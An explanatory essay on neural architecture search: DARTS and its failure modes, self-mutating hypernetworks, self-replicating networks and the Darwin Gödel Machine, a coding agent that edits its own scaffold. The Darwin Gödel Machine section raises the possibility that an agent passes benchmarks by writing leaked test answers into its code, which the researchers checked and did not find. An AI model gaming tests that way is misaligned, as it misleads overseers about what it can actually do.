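Each unit in a logic gate network learns which gate to apply, but not which units to connect to. Four years before those networks appeared, *DARTS: Differentiable Architecture Search* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) used the same approach, training a mixture and then rounding it, to choose both the operations in a network and the connections between them. DARTS needs hundreds of times less computation than the most accurate searches before it, but it often chooses bad architectures, and researchers disagree about why.

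### What the search can choose

DARTS designs a small block called a cell, and the network is a stack of copies of it. A cell takes its two inputs from the two cells before it. It then has four intermediate nodes, each of which receives a connection, or edge, from both inputs and from every earlier node. That makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. In the version for image recognition, every edge has the same menu of eight operations:

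- Four kinds of convolution, which move a small grid of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position.
- Two kinds of pooling, which replace each value with the average or the maximum of the values around it.
- A skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.
- Zero, which outputs only zeros and so stands for a missing connection.

Only the convolutions have weights to learn.

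During the search, each edge runs all eight operations and mixes their outputs. Every operation o has an architecture number αₒ, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of o = e^(αₒ) / (sum of e^α over all eight operations)

edge output = sum over all eight operations of (share of o) × o(x)

All the architecture numbers start at 0, so each operation starts with a share of 12.5%. Raising one number to 1 gives that operation 28% and leaves the others with about 10% each. Because the shares are continuous, backpropagation can compute gradients for the architecture numbers as well as the weights. Researchers call this network, which contains every candidate at once, the supernet.

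DARTS designs two cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that shrinks it. Each cell has 14 edges with 8 candidate operations per edge, so there are 2 × 14 × 8 = 224 architecture numbers. After the search, each intermediate node keeps its two strongest incoming edges, with one operation on each. Liu and colleagues count about 10⁹ possible cells, and so about 10¹⁸ pairs. If the cells kept all their edges, with one operation on each, there would be about 10²⁵ combinations.

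### Two nested optimisations

The best operation for an edge depends on the weights, and the best weights depend on the operations. DARTS therefore trains both together, but on different images. Half of the training images determine the weights. The other half, the validation images, determine the architecture numbers, so that an operation can't gain a larger share just by memorising the images it trained on. This gives one optimisation inside another:

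find the α that minimises L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

Here α stands for all the architecture numbers, w for all the weights, and L_train and L_val for the errors on the two halves of the data. An exact solution would require training the weights to completion before every change to α. DARTS uses a single training step instead, and alternates between two updates:

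1. Change α to reduce L_val(w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), α). This is the validation error that the network would have after one more training step of size ξ, where ∇L_train is the gradient for the weights.
2. Change w to reduce L_train(w, α).

Liu and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a problem that has one weight and one architecture number:

L_train = (w − α)², L_val = αw − 2α + 1

Training always brings the weight w to the architecture parameter α, so the validation error after training is (α − 1)² and the best α is 1. The search estimates how w will respond to a change in α by looking ahead one training step of size ξ. With ξ = 0, it leaves out that response and stops at α = 2, where the validation error is 1. With ξ = 0.1, it stops at about α = 1.67. With ξ = 0.5, one step takes w all the way to α, and the search reaches α = 1. Training a real network takes many thousands of steps, so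 looking one step ahead captures only part of the response.

The gradient for α also involves one second derivative for every pairing of an architecture number with a weight. With 224 architecture numbers and a million weights, there would be 224 million of these derivatives. DARTS avoids calculating them by comparing the gradient for α at two slightly different settings of the weights.

### Error and compute

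Liu and colleagues trained a supernet of eight cells for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), which took a day on one graphics processor (GPU). They did this four times, trained each resulting design briefly and kept the best. They then discarded the weights from the search, stacked 20 cells into a larger network and trained it from scratch. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the results were:

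| Search method | Test error | GPU days for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, looking one step ahead | 2.76% | 4 |
| DARTS with ξ = 0 | 3.00% | 1.5 |
| Random search | 3.29% | 4 |

The random search trained 24 randomly chosen architectures for 100 epochs each and kept the best. It came within about half a percentage point of DARTS, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters. Even a random search finds a good network in a well-designed space.

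### Why a good mixture can give a bad architecture

Suppose an edge should output 1, and operations A, B and C output 0, 2 and 0.8. An equal mixture of A and B outputs 1, so its error is zero. Keeping only A or only B gives a squared error of 1. Keeping only C would give a squared error of 0.04, but the mixture doesn't use C.

Starting with all three operations doesn't solve the problem. Equal shares give an output of about 0.93, and the quickest way to raise it is to give B more weight. Gradient descent on the architecture numbers ends with about 30% A, 37% B and 33% C, where the error is zero and so is the gradient. Rounding then keeps only B, which has the largest share, and the error rises to 1.

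Liu and colleagues warned of this discretisation gap in their conclusion. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (Zhou, El-Khamy and Song, 2025) cites an edge where the top three operations had nearly equal shares of 17.6%, 17.4% and 17.0%. Training the final network from scratch lets its convolutions adapt to the removal of the other operations, so the damage is usually smaller than in this example. But the search has already chosen operations for how well they work in a mixture rather than alone.

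### Collapse into skip connections

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) tested DARTS on four smaller sets of operations, which should have made the search easier. The first had two operations per edge, preselected from the original set. The second had a convolution and a skip connection, and the third added zero to these two. The fourth had a convolution and "noise", which replaces its input with random numbers and should never be chosen.

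On the first three menus, DARTS chose mostly skip connections. On the fourth, it chose noise for five of the eight edges in one of its cells. Zela and colleagues tested DARTS with each menu on three sets of images. In nine of the 12 tests, it did worse than a random search that also shared weights between candidates. Random search did worse only on the menu with noise.

The supernet kept improving during these failures. In another test, Zela and colleagues made the search space so small that they could train all 81 possible architectures and find the best. DARTS came close to the best architecture, then began to select worse ones after about 40 epochs, although the supernet's validation error did not get worse. The researchers conclude that the optimisation reduces the validation error, but that the resulting architectures generalise poorly.

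Bad architectures tended to come from searches that ended in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the architecture numbers quickly raise the validation error. Zela and colleagues measured sharpness as the curvature in the steepest direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Across 24 architectures from the first menu, this curvature had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. Rounding moves the architecture numbers away from the minimum. Near the minimum, the error rises by roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance moved, so at a distance of 1, a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the error, while a curvature of 10 adds 5. In their measurements, rounding never caused a large loss of accuracy when the curvature was low.

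The loss at rounding does not fully explain the poor test results, because the final networks are trained with new weights and can recover from it. High curvature may instead be a sign that the search has fitted its architecture numbers too closely to the supernet's particular weights.

A rise in curvature is still a useful warning. Zela and colleagues stopped the search when curvature had risen by more than a third in five epochs, and returned the architecture from five epochs earlier. On the menu with noise, this cut the average error on CIFAR-10 from 6.95% to 4.17%. Another fix, RobustDARTS, runs the search with four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and keeps the best result. It beat DARTS in 11 of the 12 tests. On the full menu, it made no real difference on CIFAR-10, for which Liu and colleagues had tuned DARTS, but it cut the error on the 100-category version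 from 20.58% to 18.01%.

Other researchers limited skip connections directly. *Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning* (2022) describes a method called P-DARTS, which randomly blocks them early in the search, then keeps only a fixed number at the end. This works, but it leaves part of the architecture for a person to decide. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) argues that the search favors skip connections because they help the supernet learn faster.

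### A large share does not mean an important operation

DARTS assumes that the operation with the largest share contributes most to the network's accuracy. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*. They fixed one edge to a single operation, trained the rest of the supernet until it converged again, and measured its accuracy. When the choice was between a convolution and a skip connection, the skip connection had the larger share on 12 of 14 edges, but the convolution gave better accuracy on half of the edges.

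Their explanation is that successive edges in a cell refine the same estimate instead of each computing something new. When they swapped edges in a trained DARTS supernet, accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%, whereas swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, reduced it from 93% to 10%. The input to an edge is therefore already close to what the edge should output, and a skip connection passes it on unchanged, while the output of a single convolution is further from that target.

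Suppose the skip connection's output has a random error with variance 1, and the convolution's has an independent error with variance 4. The mixture with the smallest variance gives the skip connection 80% and the convolution 20%:

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

The convolution improves the result despite its small share, but rounding removes it, and the variance returns to 1. If most edges round this way, the network has little left that can learn. The skip connection's larger share is correct for the mixture, and Wang and colleagues found that the skip connections' lead grew as the supernet became more accurate, so better training can lead to a worse choice of architecture.

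They replaced the rounding rule with a test of each operation. For each edge, they removed one operation at a time, kept the one whose removal lowered validation accuracy most, and trained the supernet for a few more epochs before moving to the next edge. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.61% and doubled the compute for the search to 0.8 GPU days. The error was 2.85% with the same extra training but the old rule for choosing operations.

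They then held all the architecture numbers at zero, so that every operation kept an equal share throughout, and chose the architecture by removal alone. The error was 2.87% on the full menu, and results on the four smaller menus were about as good as before. In this version, gradient descent trains only the weights, and the architecture is chosen by trial and error. This undermines the case for DARTS, which was meant to choose the architecture by gradient descent.

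### Whether the nested optimisation is to blame

Liu and colleagues had tried training both the weights and the architecture numbers on all the images, without separate data for the architecture numbers. The error was 3.56% when they updated the two simultaneously and 4.16% when they alternated, both worse than random search. The researchers suspected that the architecture numbers had overfitted, meaning that they suited the training images but not new ones.

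Hou, Jin and Chen (2021), in *Single-DARTS*, argue instead that the separation causes the collapse. A convolution starts with random weights and at first mostly adds noise. If a training step improves it on one batch of images and the search then updates the architecture numbers on the same batch, the convolution's share reflects the improvement. Their analysis implies that hardly any of the improvement from a single step shows on a different batch. The skip connection needs no training, so it takes an early lead, and softmax tends to widen that lead.

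They tested this on NAS-Bench-201, a search space in which other researchers had already trained every architecture, so anyone can look up how good a choice is. In one comparison, only the data differed:

- Different halves of the data for weights and architecture numbers: 61.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.
- The same half, but different batches: 84.3%.
- The same batch: 94.3%.

This is strong evidence that the separation can cause the collapse, but it is not the only cause. With the nested optimisation left in place, cutting the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.001 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 91.5%. Hou and colleagues' analysis does predict that a higher learning rate brings on the collapse sooner. Changing how the search picks its final operations also helps on the same benchmark, as Wang and colleagues' results show:

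| Method on NAS-Bench-201 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| DARTS | 54.3% |
| Random search with shared weights | 87.7% |
| DARTS, choosing by removal | 88.1% |
| Equal shares throughout, choosing by removal | 93.8% |
| Single-DARTS | 94.36% |
| Best architecture in the space | 94.37% |

Single-DARTS also did well with the original set of operations, with an error of 2.46% on CIFAR-10. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' results, although Hou and colleagues searched on a larger set of images and replaced softmax with a function that lets each operation's share rise independently of the others.

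Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Operation-Level Early Stopping for Robustifying Differentiable NAS*, trace the problem to overfitting. As the search goes on, convolutions overfit the images that train their weights and become less useful on the validation images that set their shares. A skip connection has no weights, so it can't overfit. On a single edge that they tracked, the convolutions' validation errors rose as their architecture numbers fell. The same happened when each operation's share was set independently of the others, so competition between the operations was not the root cause.

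Their remedy keeps the nested optimisation but stops training an operation once its gradients on the two halves of the data point in clearly different directions. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 2.30%, with almost the same amount of computation as DARTS. The two accounts are compatible, since convolutions may lose early in a search because they are untrained and later because they have overfitted.

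### Forcing a choice or avoiding one

All of these explanations leave a gap between a mixture of operations and a single operation. Subbotko, Jablonski and Bilinski (2024), in *The devil is in discretization discrepancy*, measured this gap on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The supernet's accuracy collapsed after they removed only the weakest 20% of its connections. The connections' shares of the mixture were still about as evenly spread as at the start of training, so even the weakest connections mattered.

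Adding a strong penalty for evenly spread shares closed the gap, and the supernet could then lose 30% of its connections without a noticeable drop in score. But the penalty also reduced the supernet's score from 70.9% to 68.1%, because it forced choices before the search had compared the options properly. Introducing the penalty gradually raised the score only to 68.8%.

Subbotko and colleagues therefore never round the shares to a single choice. They fix the shares partway through training, continue to train the weights, and use the whole mixture as the final network. Their largest network scored 75.3% and took 5.5 GPU days in total. Keeping the mixture removes the discretisation gap, but the final network has to run every candidate, so the method suits only search spaces small enough to make that practical.

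They also used Zela and colleagues' four menus to train weights and architecture numbers on all the data, in separate batches. Curvature stayed low, which supports the case against splitting the data, but they didn't report the accuracy of the resulting architectures.

Methods for estimating gradients through discrete choices help less here than one might expect. *PEML* (2026), which searches for ways to adapt a language model to several tasks, reports that rounding to discrete choices lost 0.7 points with plain softmax, 0.6 with Gumbel-softmax and 1.1 with the straight-through estimator. Despite its smaller loss, Gumbel-softmax had a lower final accuracy than plain softmax.

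### Smooth Activation DARTS and later work

Smooth Activation DARTS, a fix by Zhou and colleagues, adds one term to the error that the search minimises when it adjusts the architecture numbers. By default, this term is the average of the architecture numbers multiplied by a coefficient that grows during the search. Minimising it pushes the numbers far below zero, which Zhou and colleagues say makes the shares change more gently.

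Large negative numbers cannot have this effect by themselves, because softmax depends only on differences. Architecture numbers of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do −8, −9 and −10. The new term also has the same gradient for every number, so it would not change the shares under plain gradient descent. It probably works through Adam, the optimiser used for the architecture numbers, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adding a large constant to every gradient makes the differences between operations relatively small, so the skip connection gains its early lead more slowly.

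Zhou and colleagues' method works, whatever the mechanism. When they started the skip connection with a share of 21.6%, against 19.6% for each of the other operations, DARTS never recovered from the imbalance, but a faster version of their method ended with a convolution clearly ahead. That version had an error of 2.51% on CIFAR-10 after a search of 0.1 GPU days.

The errors on the four small menus show how far the repairs have come:

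| Menu on each edge | DARTS | Random search with shared weights | RobustDARTS | Choosing by removal | Smooth Activation DARTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84% | 3.23% | 2.78% | 3.50% | 2.78% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85% | 3.66% | 3.31% | 2.79% | 3.02% |
| Convolution, skip or zero | 3.34% | 2.95% | 2.51% | 2.49% | 2.49% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 8.07% | 3.56% | 2.64% | 2.87% |

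The figures come from different research groups, so differences of a few tenths may reflect how each group trained its final networks. All three repairs avoid the worst failures, but the newest is not clearly better than choosing by removal, which is four years older.

Smooth Activation DARTS also helps less with the discretisation gap than with skip connections. On the edges where the two leading operations were closest, their shares differed by about one percentage point. That is ten times the difference under Beta-DARTS, an earlier fix, but still little reason to discard one of them.

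Work from 2026 has made the search more stable or restricted what it does. In *MIDAS* (2026), the network calculates the shares from each input instead of using the same shares for every image. Over 100 epochs, twice the usual length, DARTS filled its cells with skip connections while MIDAS stayed stable. *DASH* (2026) chooses full or linear attention for each layer of a model, freezing all the weights and training only the architecture numbers. Its developers also tried updating the weights during the search and using the straight-through estimator, but neither consistently improved the results. The discretisation gap remains a problem. *Active-DiNTS* (2026) points out that rounding drops connections just below the cutoff, even when the network relied on them.

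### What no repair changes

People still choose which operations the search can use. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the search as a choice from a predefined set of operations, and Active-DiNTS has five options for each edge within its cells. DARTS can combine the operations in its set in an enormous number of ways, but it cannot create a new one, whereas a language model can write one as code.

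The supernet also has to hold and train all the candidates together. A DARTS cell runs 112 candidate operations to choose eight, and doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the computation. To fit the supernet on one GPU, Liu and colleagues searched with eight narrow cells and built the final network from 20 wider ones. When they searched with 20 cells, they had to make each one narrower still, and the error rose slightly, from 2.76% to 2.88%. Zhou and colleagues' faster version saves computation by sending only part of the data on each edge through the mixture, but it still has to include every candidate. A program has far too many possible edits to train them all together this way.

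Finally, DARTS is separate from the network it designs. The finished network cannot revise its own architecture because it contains no architecture numbers, no rule for updating them and no rounding step. Finding a better network does not improve DARTS either. Its next search starts with the same candidate operations, the same update rules and all its architecture numbers reset to zero.

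## Networks that mutate themselves

A network can also improve without gradients. It produces changed copies of itself, a test scores each copy, and selection keeps the best ones. The changes can be discrete, because the score only has to be measurable. For example, running the two-weight network once with multiplication and once with addition shows which works better, something the gradient could not show. Each candidate is also a complete network instead of a mixture, so there is no discretisation gap.

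Ordinary evolutionary algorithms change a network from outside, usually by adding random noise. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025), Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues have the network generate its own changes, so that selection can also improve how it changes. Researchers had been working towards this since the 1990s.

### Undoing changes or keeping many versions

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a method that undoes a program's changes to itself unless the program has received reward faster since making them. In one version, the learner is a table of probabilities for choosing instructions. One of the instructions raises a probability in the table, so the learner can change how often it changes itself.

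The success-story algorithm saves the old values before each change. At each check, it requires the average reward per step to rise from the oldest surviving batch of changes to the newest:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Here R(t) is the total reward up to the current step t, and t₁ and t₂ are the steps at which the surviving batches began. Suppose the learner began one batch at step 100 with a total reward of 10 and another at step 200 with 30, and its total is 45 at step 300. Its average reward per step is 0.15 over its whole life, 0.175 since the first batch and 0.15 since the second. The algorithm therefore undoes the second batch and keeps the first.

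In one experiment, the learner had to compute a series of increasingly hard formulas, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. It succeeded after about 100 million trials, while random search would need about 10¹⁷ for the last formula alone. Some of this advantage came from practising on the easier formulas first. The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 survived. But the algorithm evaluates each batch of changes by a single history, so a harmful change can survive if the task gets easier just afterwards.

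Kirsch and Schmidhuber instead keep many versions of a network. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with a self-referential network with random weights. It repeatedly picks a stored version, favouring those that have earned more reward, and runs it for 1,000 steps, during which the network changes its own weights. It then stores the result as a new version.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared their self-modifying network with hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best version. The first task was to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The self-modifying network solved it after about 40 rounds, no faster than hill climbing. In CartPole, where a simulated cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, it improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this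 as a sign that selection had also favoured better ways of self-modifying. They leave open whether selection should count as an outside optimiser.

### Networks that copy their own weights

In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network to output its own weights, much as a self-printing program outputs its own text. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs contains 10,000 weights, so it cannot output them all at once. Their network instead receives the address of one weight and outputs that weight. The addresses enter through fixed random connections, which the network does not have to reproduce.

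Self-copying and other tasks interfered with each other. A network that both copied itself and classified handwritten digits got 90.4% of the digits right, compared with 96.3% for an identical network that only classified them. The first network's copying got worse as training went on.

Accurate copying is also not useful by itself. Chang and Lipson took a network whose only task was to copy itself and repeatedly replaced its weights with its own outputs. Without further training between replacements, the weights quickly shrank towards zero, and a network with all-zero weights copies itself perfectly but does nothing else.

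According to Pedersen and colleagues, networks of this kind lost their ability to do other tasks after some generations because the copies were imperfect. In 2021, Randazzo and colleagues made replication more stable by copying some weights exactly and training the network so that a slightly damaged parent still produced offspring close to the original. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that networks that output their own weights hardly count as self-replicating, because they depend on outside software to train and copy them.

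Selection can also improve the copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), 100 models compete for a fixed amount of computation, and a model gains an advantage only by producing more working offspring. In generations 1 to 3, just 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked, but over 16 generations the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Selection favored no ability other than copying accurately and with little computation.

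### How a hypernetwork changes its own copy

Pedersen and colleagues avoid copying errors by having ordinary software copy the parent exactly. The parent network produces only the changes.

The system is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. Its input is the other network's computational graph, which has a node for each layer and links that show which layers feed into which. The hypernetwork stores 32 numbers for each type of node and adjusts them for each node according to its neighbours. An output layer then turns each node's numbers into weights.

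The hypernetwork uses this process in two ways. From the graph of a small network that plays a game, it produces that network's weights, and the game score becomes the hypernetwork's own score. From its own graph, it produces random changes for its offspring:

1. Software makes an exact copy of the parent.
2. For each node in its own graph, the parent sets the spread of several random numbers with an average of zero, and the software draws them.
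3. A fixed layer of random weights expands these into one number for each weight in the node. The software limits each number to between −0.1 and 0.1.
4. The parent multiplies the numbers by a mutation rate between 0 and 1, which it sets separately for each node.
5. The software adds a little noise, typically about 0.001, and then adds the results to the copy's weights.

Apart from the noise, a weight can change by up to 0.05 with a mutation rate of 0.5, but by at most 0.001 with a rate of 0.01.

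The weights that set the mutation rate also mutate, and offspring inherit them. When every network plays badly, a parent with varied offspring is more likely to have a good one. Once a network plays well, large changes usually make its offspring worse, so selection favours lower rates. In most of the experiments, each node produces five possible rates and uses the highest, so variation stops only if all five fall. Because the noise is constant, variation can start again later.

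The fixed layer in step 3 is needed for the same reason as Chang and Lipson's addresses. If it turned 32 random numbers into 1,000 changes, it would contain 32,000 weights, far more than it could produce changes for. Keeping these weights fixed avoids the problem, but it means that, apart from the limits and the noise, every change to a node is a combination of the same 32 random patterns, and the hypernetwork cannot learn better ones. The self-referential weight matrix needs no such layer, because it reuses the same few numbers for many weights.

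### Recovering from reversed controls

Pedersen and colleagues first tested whether a population of networks could adapt when CartPole's controls changed. Each generation had 30 networks, the ten best so far and two offspring of each. A perfect score was 500 steps. The left and right controls swapped at generation 600 and swapped back at generation 1,000. The run ended at generation 1,500.

In all ten runs, the best hypernetworks returned to a perfect score after both switches, usually within a few generations. The differences between networks in the population grew soon after each switch.

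The researchers ran five other evolutionary algorithms ten times each, with the same population size. All five found high-scoring networks before the first switch, but none recovered consistently after both switches. One, OpenES, had near-perfect scores at the end only because it had never moved away from its original solution, which worked again once the controls switched back.

Neither an adjustable mutation rate nor a varied population is enough by itself. SAMR failed although it also gives each network its own inherited mutation rate, and GESMR failed although it produced far more varied populations than any other method. The hypernetwork's advantage may come from how it produces weights, since a small change to it can change many of the player's weights together. Pedersen and colleagues did not test a hypernetwork with a fixed mutation rate, which would have helped separate this effect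 from that of the adjustable rate.

The other experiments did not include other methods for comparison. In LunarLander-Switch, the network lands a small rocket, and the order of its four actions reverses at the same generations as in CartPole. With a population of 300, the best networks quickly regained high scores after both switches in all three runs.

In Ant-v5, the network controls a four-legged robot and the task stays the same. The robot can score about 1,000 by standing still, because it avoids the penalties for falling. The runs passed this score at different times, and the variation in the population then dropped sharply. After 1,000 generations, scores were consistently above 2,000, but no run came close to the maximum of about 4,000.

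A simpler test on a grid shows why a population can adapt better than a single line of descent. Partway through the run, the best location changed. The champion before the change left no lasting line, and the later champion came from a parallel one. Archives of language-model agents keep weaker versions for a similar reason.

### Whether the architecture evolves

Pedersen and colleagues list the optimisation of "non-differentiable or discrete architectures" as an advantage of their method. Their experiments do not test this for architectures, because the game-playing network and the hypernetwork kept the same architecture in every run and only numbers changed. The method did work on CartPole and LunarLander, where the score has no gradient because it depends on discrete actions.

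Selection could handle changes in architecture, because it needs only a score for each finished network. A graph hypernetwork can also produce weights for architectures it has not processed before. But this hypernetwork has no output that adds a layer or changes a connection. Pedersen and colleagues leave such changes, including changes to the hypernetwork's own architecture, to future work.

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved network architectures. Each network has a 100-bit genotype, which a separate decoder network translates into Python code. The code specifies the network's layers and some of its training settings. Each network starts with random weights, and gradient descent trains it both to classify handwritten digits and to copy genotypes. It then copies its own genotype, and any copying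 errors become mutations in its offspring. More accurate classifiers have more offspring, but an offspring survives only if its code runs.

One mutation moved a layer from copying to classification. This raised accuracy from 93% to 96%, but errors per copied genotype rose from less than 0.02 to 5.5, and only about 6% of the offspring survived. One survivor had six further mutations that reversed the move and brought the error rate back down. Over 6,000 generations of 1,000 networks, the average number of errors per copy fell from as many as 7 to 0.04, partly because the genotype also sets how much of the training goes into copying, so selection could act on that amount.

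Networks in this system pass on their architecture but not their weights, whereas Pedersen and colleagues' hypernetworks have a fixed architecture and pass on their weights. The choice of architectures is also limited, because Shvartzman and Ram trained the decoder on a million example programs built from layer types they had picked by hand, and kept the decoder fixed during evolution.

### The cost of selection

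Selection gets much less information from each test than gradient descent gets from each backward pass. A backward pass computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, while testing a changed copy gives a single score, which shows whether the whole change helped but not which weight was responsible.

The disadvantage of random changes compared with gradient steps grows with the size of the network. For small steps of equal length, a random step changes the error by roughly 1/√n as much as a step along the gradient, where n is the number of weights. With a million weights, that is about a thousandth as much, and half of the random steps increase the error. The best of 100 random steps achieves only about 2.5 thousandths of the improvement from one gradient step.

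Chang and Lipson trained a copying network with 20,100 weights. Hill climbing needed about 5,000 passes through the weights to match what plain gradient descent achieved in 10, although each hill-climbing pass took less computation because it needed no backward step. Gradient methods have less of an advantage in games, where they usually have to estimate the gradient from noisy scores.

A network that learns to produce its own changes could do better than random steps, but Pedersen and colleagues say that producing them takes much more computation than drawing random noise, and that the hypernetwork grows quickly with the network it controls. Suppose 32 numbers feed each output layer and the largest layer of the game-playing network has 1,024 weights. The output layer that produces those weights then needs about 33,000 weights. The fixed random layer has to produce a change for each of these,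 so it contains about a million numbers. If the largest layer had a million weights, these figures would be 32 million and about a billion. The researchers suggest making the first output layer fixed and random as well, which would reduce the computation but leave less of the hypernetwork open to change.

Evolving architectures takes a lot of computation for a different reason, which is that each candidate needs its own training. Shvartzman and Ram's generations took 17.5 minutes on average on eight GPUs, so 6,000 generations would take about 73 days. The main DARTS search took four days on one GPU, though Shvartzman and Ram were studying evolution rather than looking for the best classifier.

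### What stays fixed

Pedersen and colleagues' hypernetwork controls how its offspring vary, but not which of them survive. The researchers set the numbers of survivors and offspring, the game and its scoring. The random layer, the limits on each change and the constant noise also stay fixed throughout a run.

The hypernetwork cannot change how the game counts points, so no mutation can raise the score that way. The score can still reward the wrong behaviour. In Ant-v5, the robot earned about 1,000 points for standing still.

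## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own source code

A test can score any change to a program, however abrupt, but searching by testing changes is practical only if a fair share of them work. Random edits almost never work. Typing at random from a set of 100 characters would produce a particular 200-character function about once in 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts. A language model trained on existing code can write the whole function at once, with names, brackets and calls that fit the rest of the program, without needing a gradient through the code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes models in this role as "intelligent mutation operators".

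*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) combines self-editing with an archive of earlier versions. The system starts with a coding agent, a program that fixes bugs and adds features to software on request, and has it edit its own source code. The language model inside the agent is frozen, so every edit changes the scaffold, which is the code around the model. The system evaluates edits with benchmark tests instead of the proofs that the Gödel machine requires.

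The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of its code, so a bad edit cannot destroy the original. Gödel Agent, which the survey by Ren and colleagues places in the same line of work, replaces parts of its own code while it is running and does not keep the old versions.

### One cycle of the search

The starting agent is deliberately simple. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, works through a task with two tools: one runs commands, and the other displays or overwrites whole files. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, each cycle goes as follows:

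1. Pick a parent. The system draws an agent at random from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Diagnose a failure. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then writes a request for one general improvement.
3. Edit the code. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, as it would for any other software project.
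4. Test the child. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

In step 1, the probability of picking an agent is proportional to its weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it.

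A child can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because later edits may improve on it. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

The material o1 reads includes the official tests for the failed task, which the parent never had access to. A child could therefore pass because the answers were written into its code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

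### Scores and edits

The researchers ran 80 cycles on each benchmark. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, while Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the same agent scored 38.0%, up from 14.0%. The search had favoured agents that did well on those 50 tasks, so the 38.0% figure probably overstates the improvement, which is a risk whenever agents are selected by their test scores.

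The best SWE-bench agent had acquired these abilities:

- It can display chosen lines of a file instead of the whole file.
- It can replace one exact piece of text without overwriting the rest of the file.
- It rejects a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again.
- It summarises the earlier conversation when this gets too long for the language model.
- It produces up to three solutions, tests them and keeps the best, with a language model to break ties.
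- It includes earlier solutions and their test results in the instructions for the next attempt.

A software engineer could have suggested any of these, but a gradient could not have found such discrete changes.

### How much comes from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
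| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a version without self-improvement, the starting agent made every edit, even after better coding agents emerged. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, which leaves 11 points for self-improvement. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this version, which is more direct evidence that self-improvement helped. Without the archive, the system made very little progress because each bad edit became the starting point for the next one.

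The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The two main controls, one without self-improvement and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each, so some of the full system's advantage may reflect greater spending. Most of the money probably went on tests, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

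### Moving the scaffold to another model

Because the edits change only the scaffold, researchers can run the finished agent with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%.

The best Polyglot agent transferred much less well to other models. The search had tested agents with o3-mini. When either Claude model replaced it, the finished agent beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point, or about three of the 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the difference is too small to show that.

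Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

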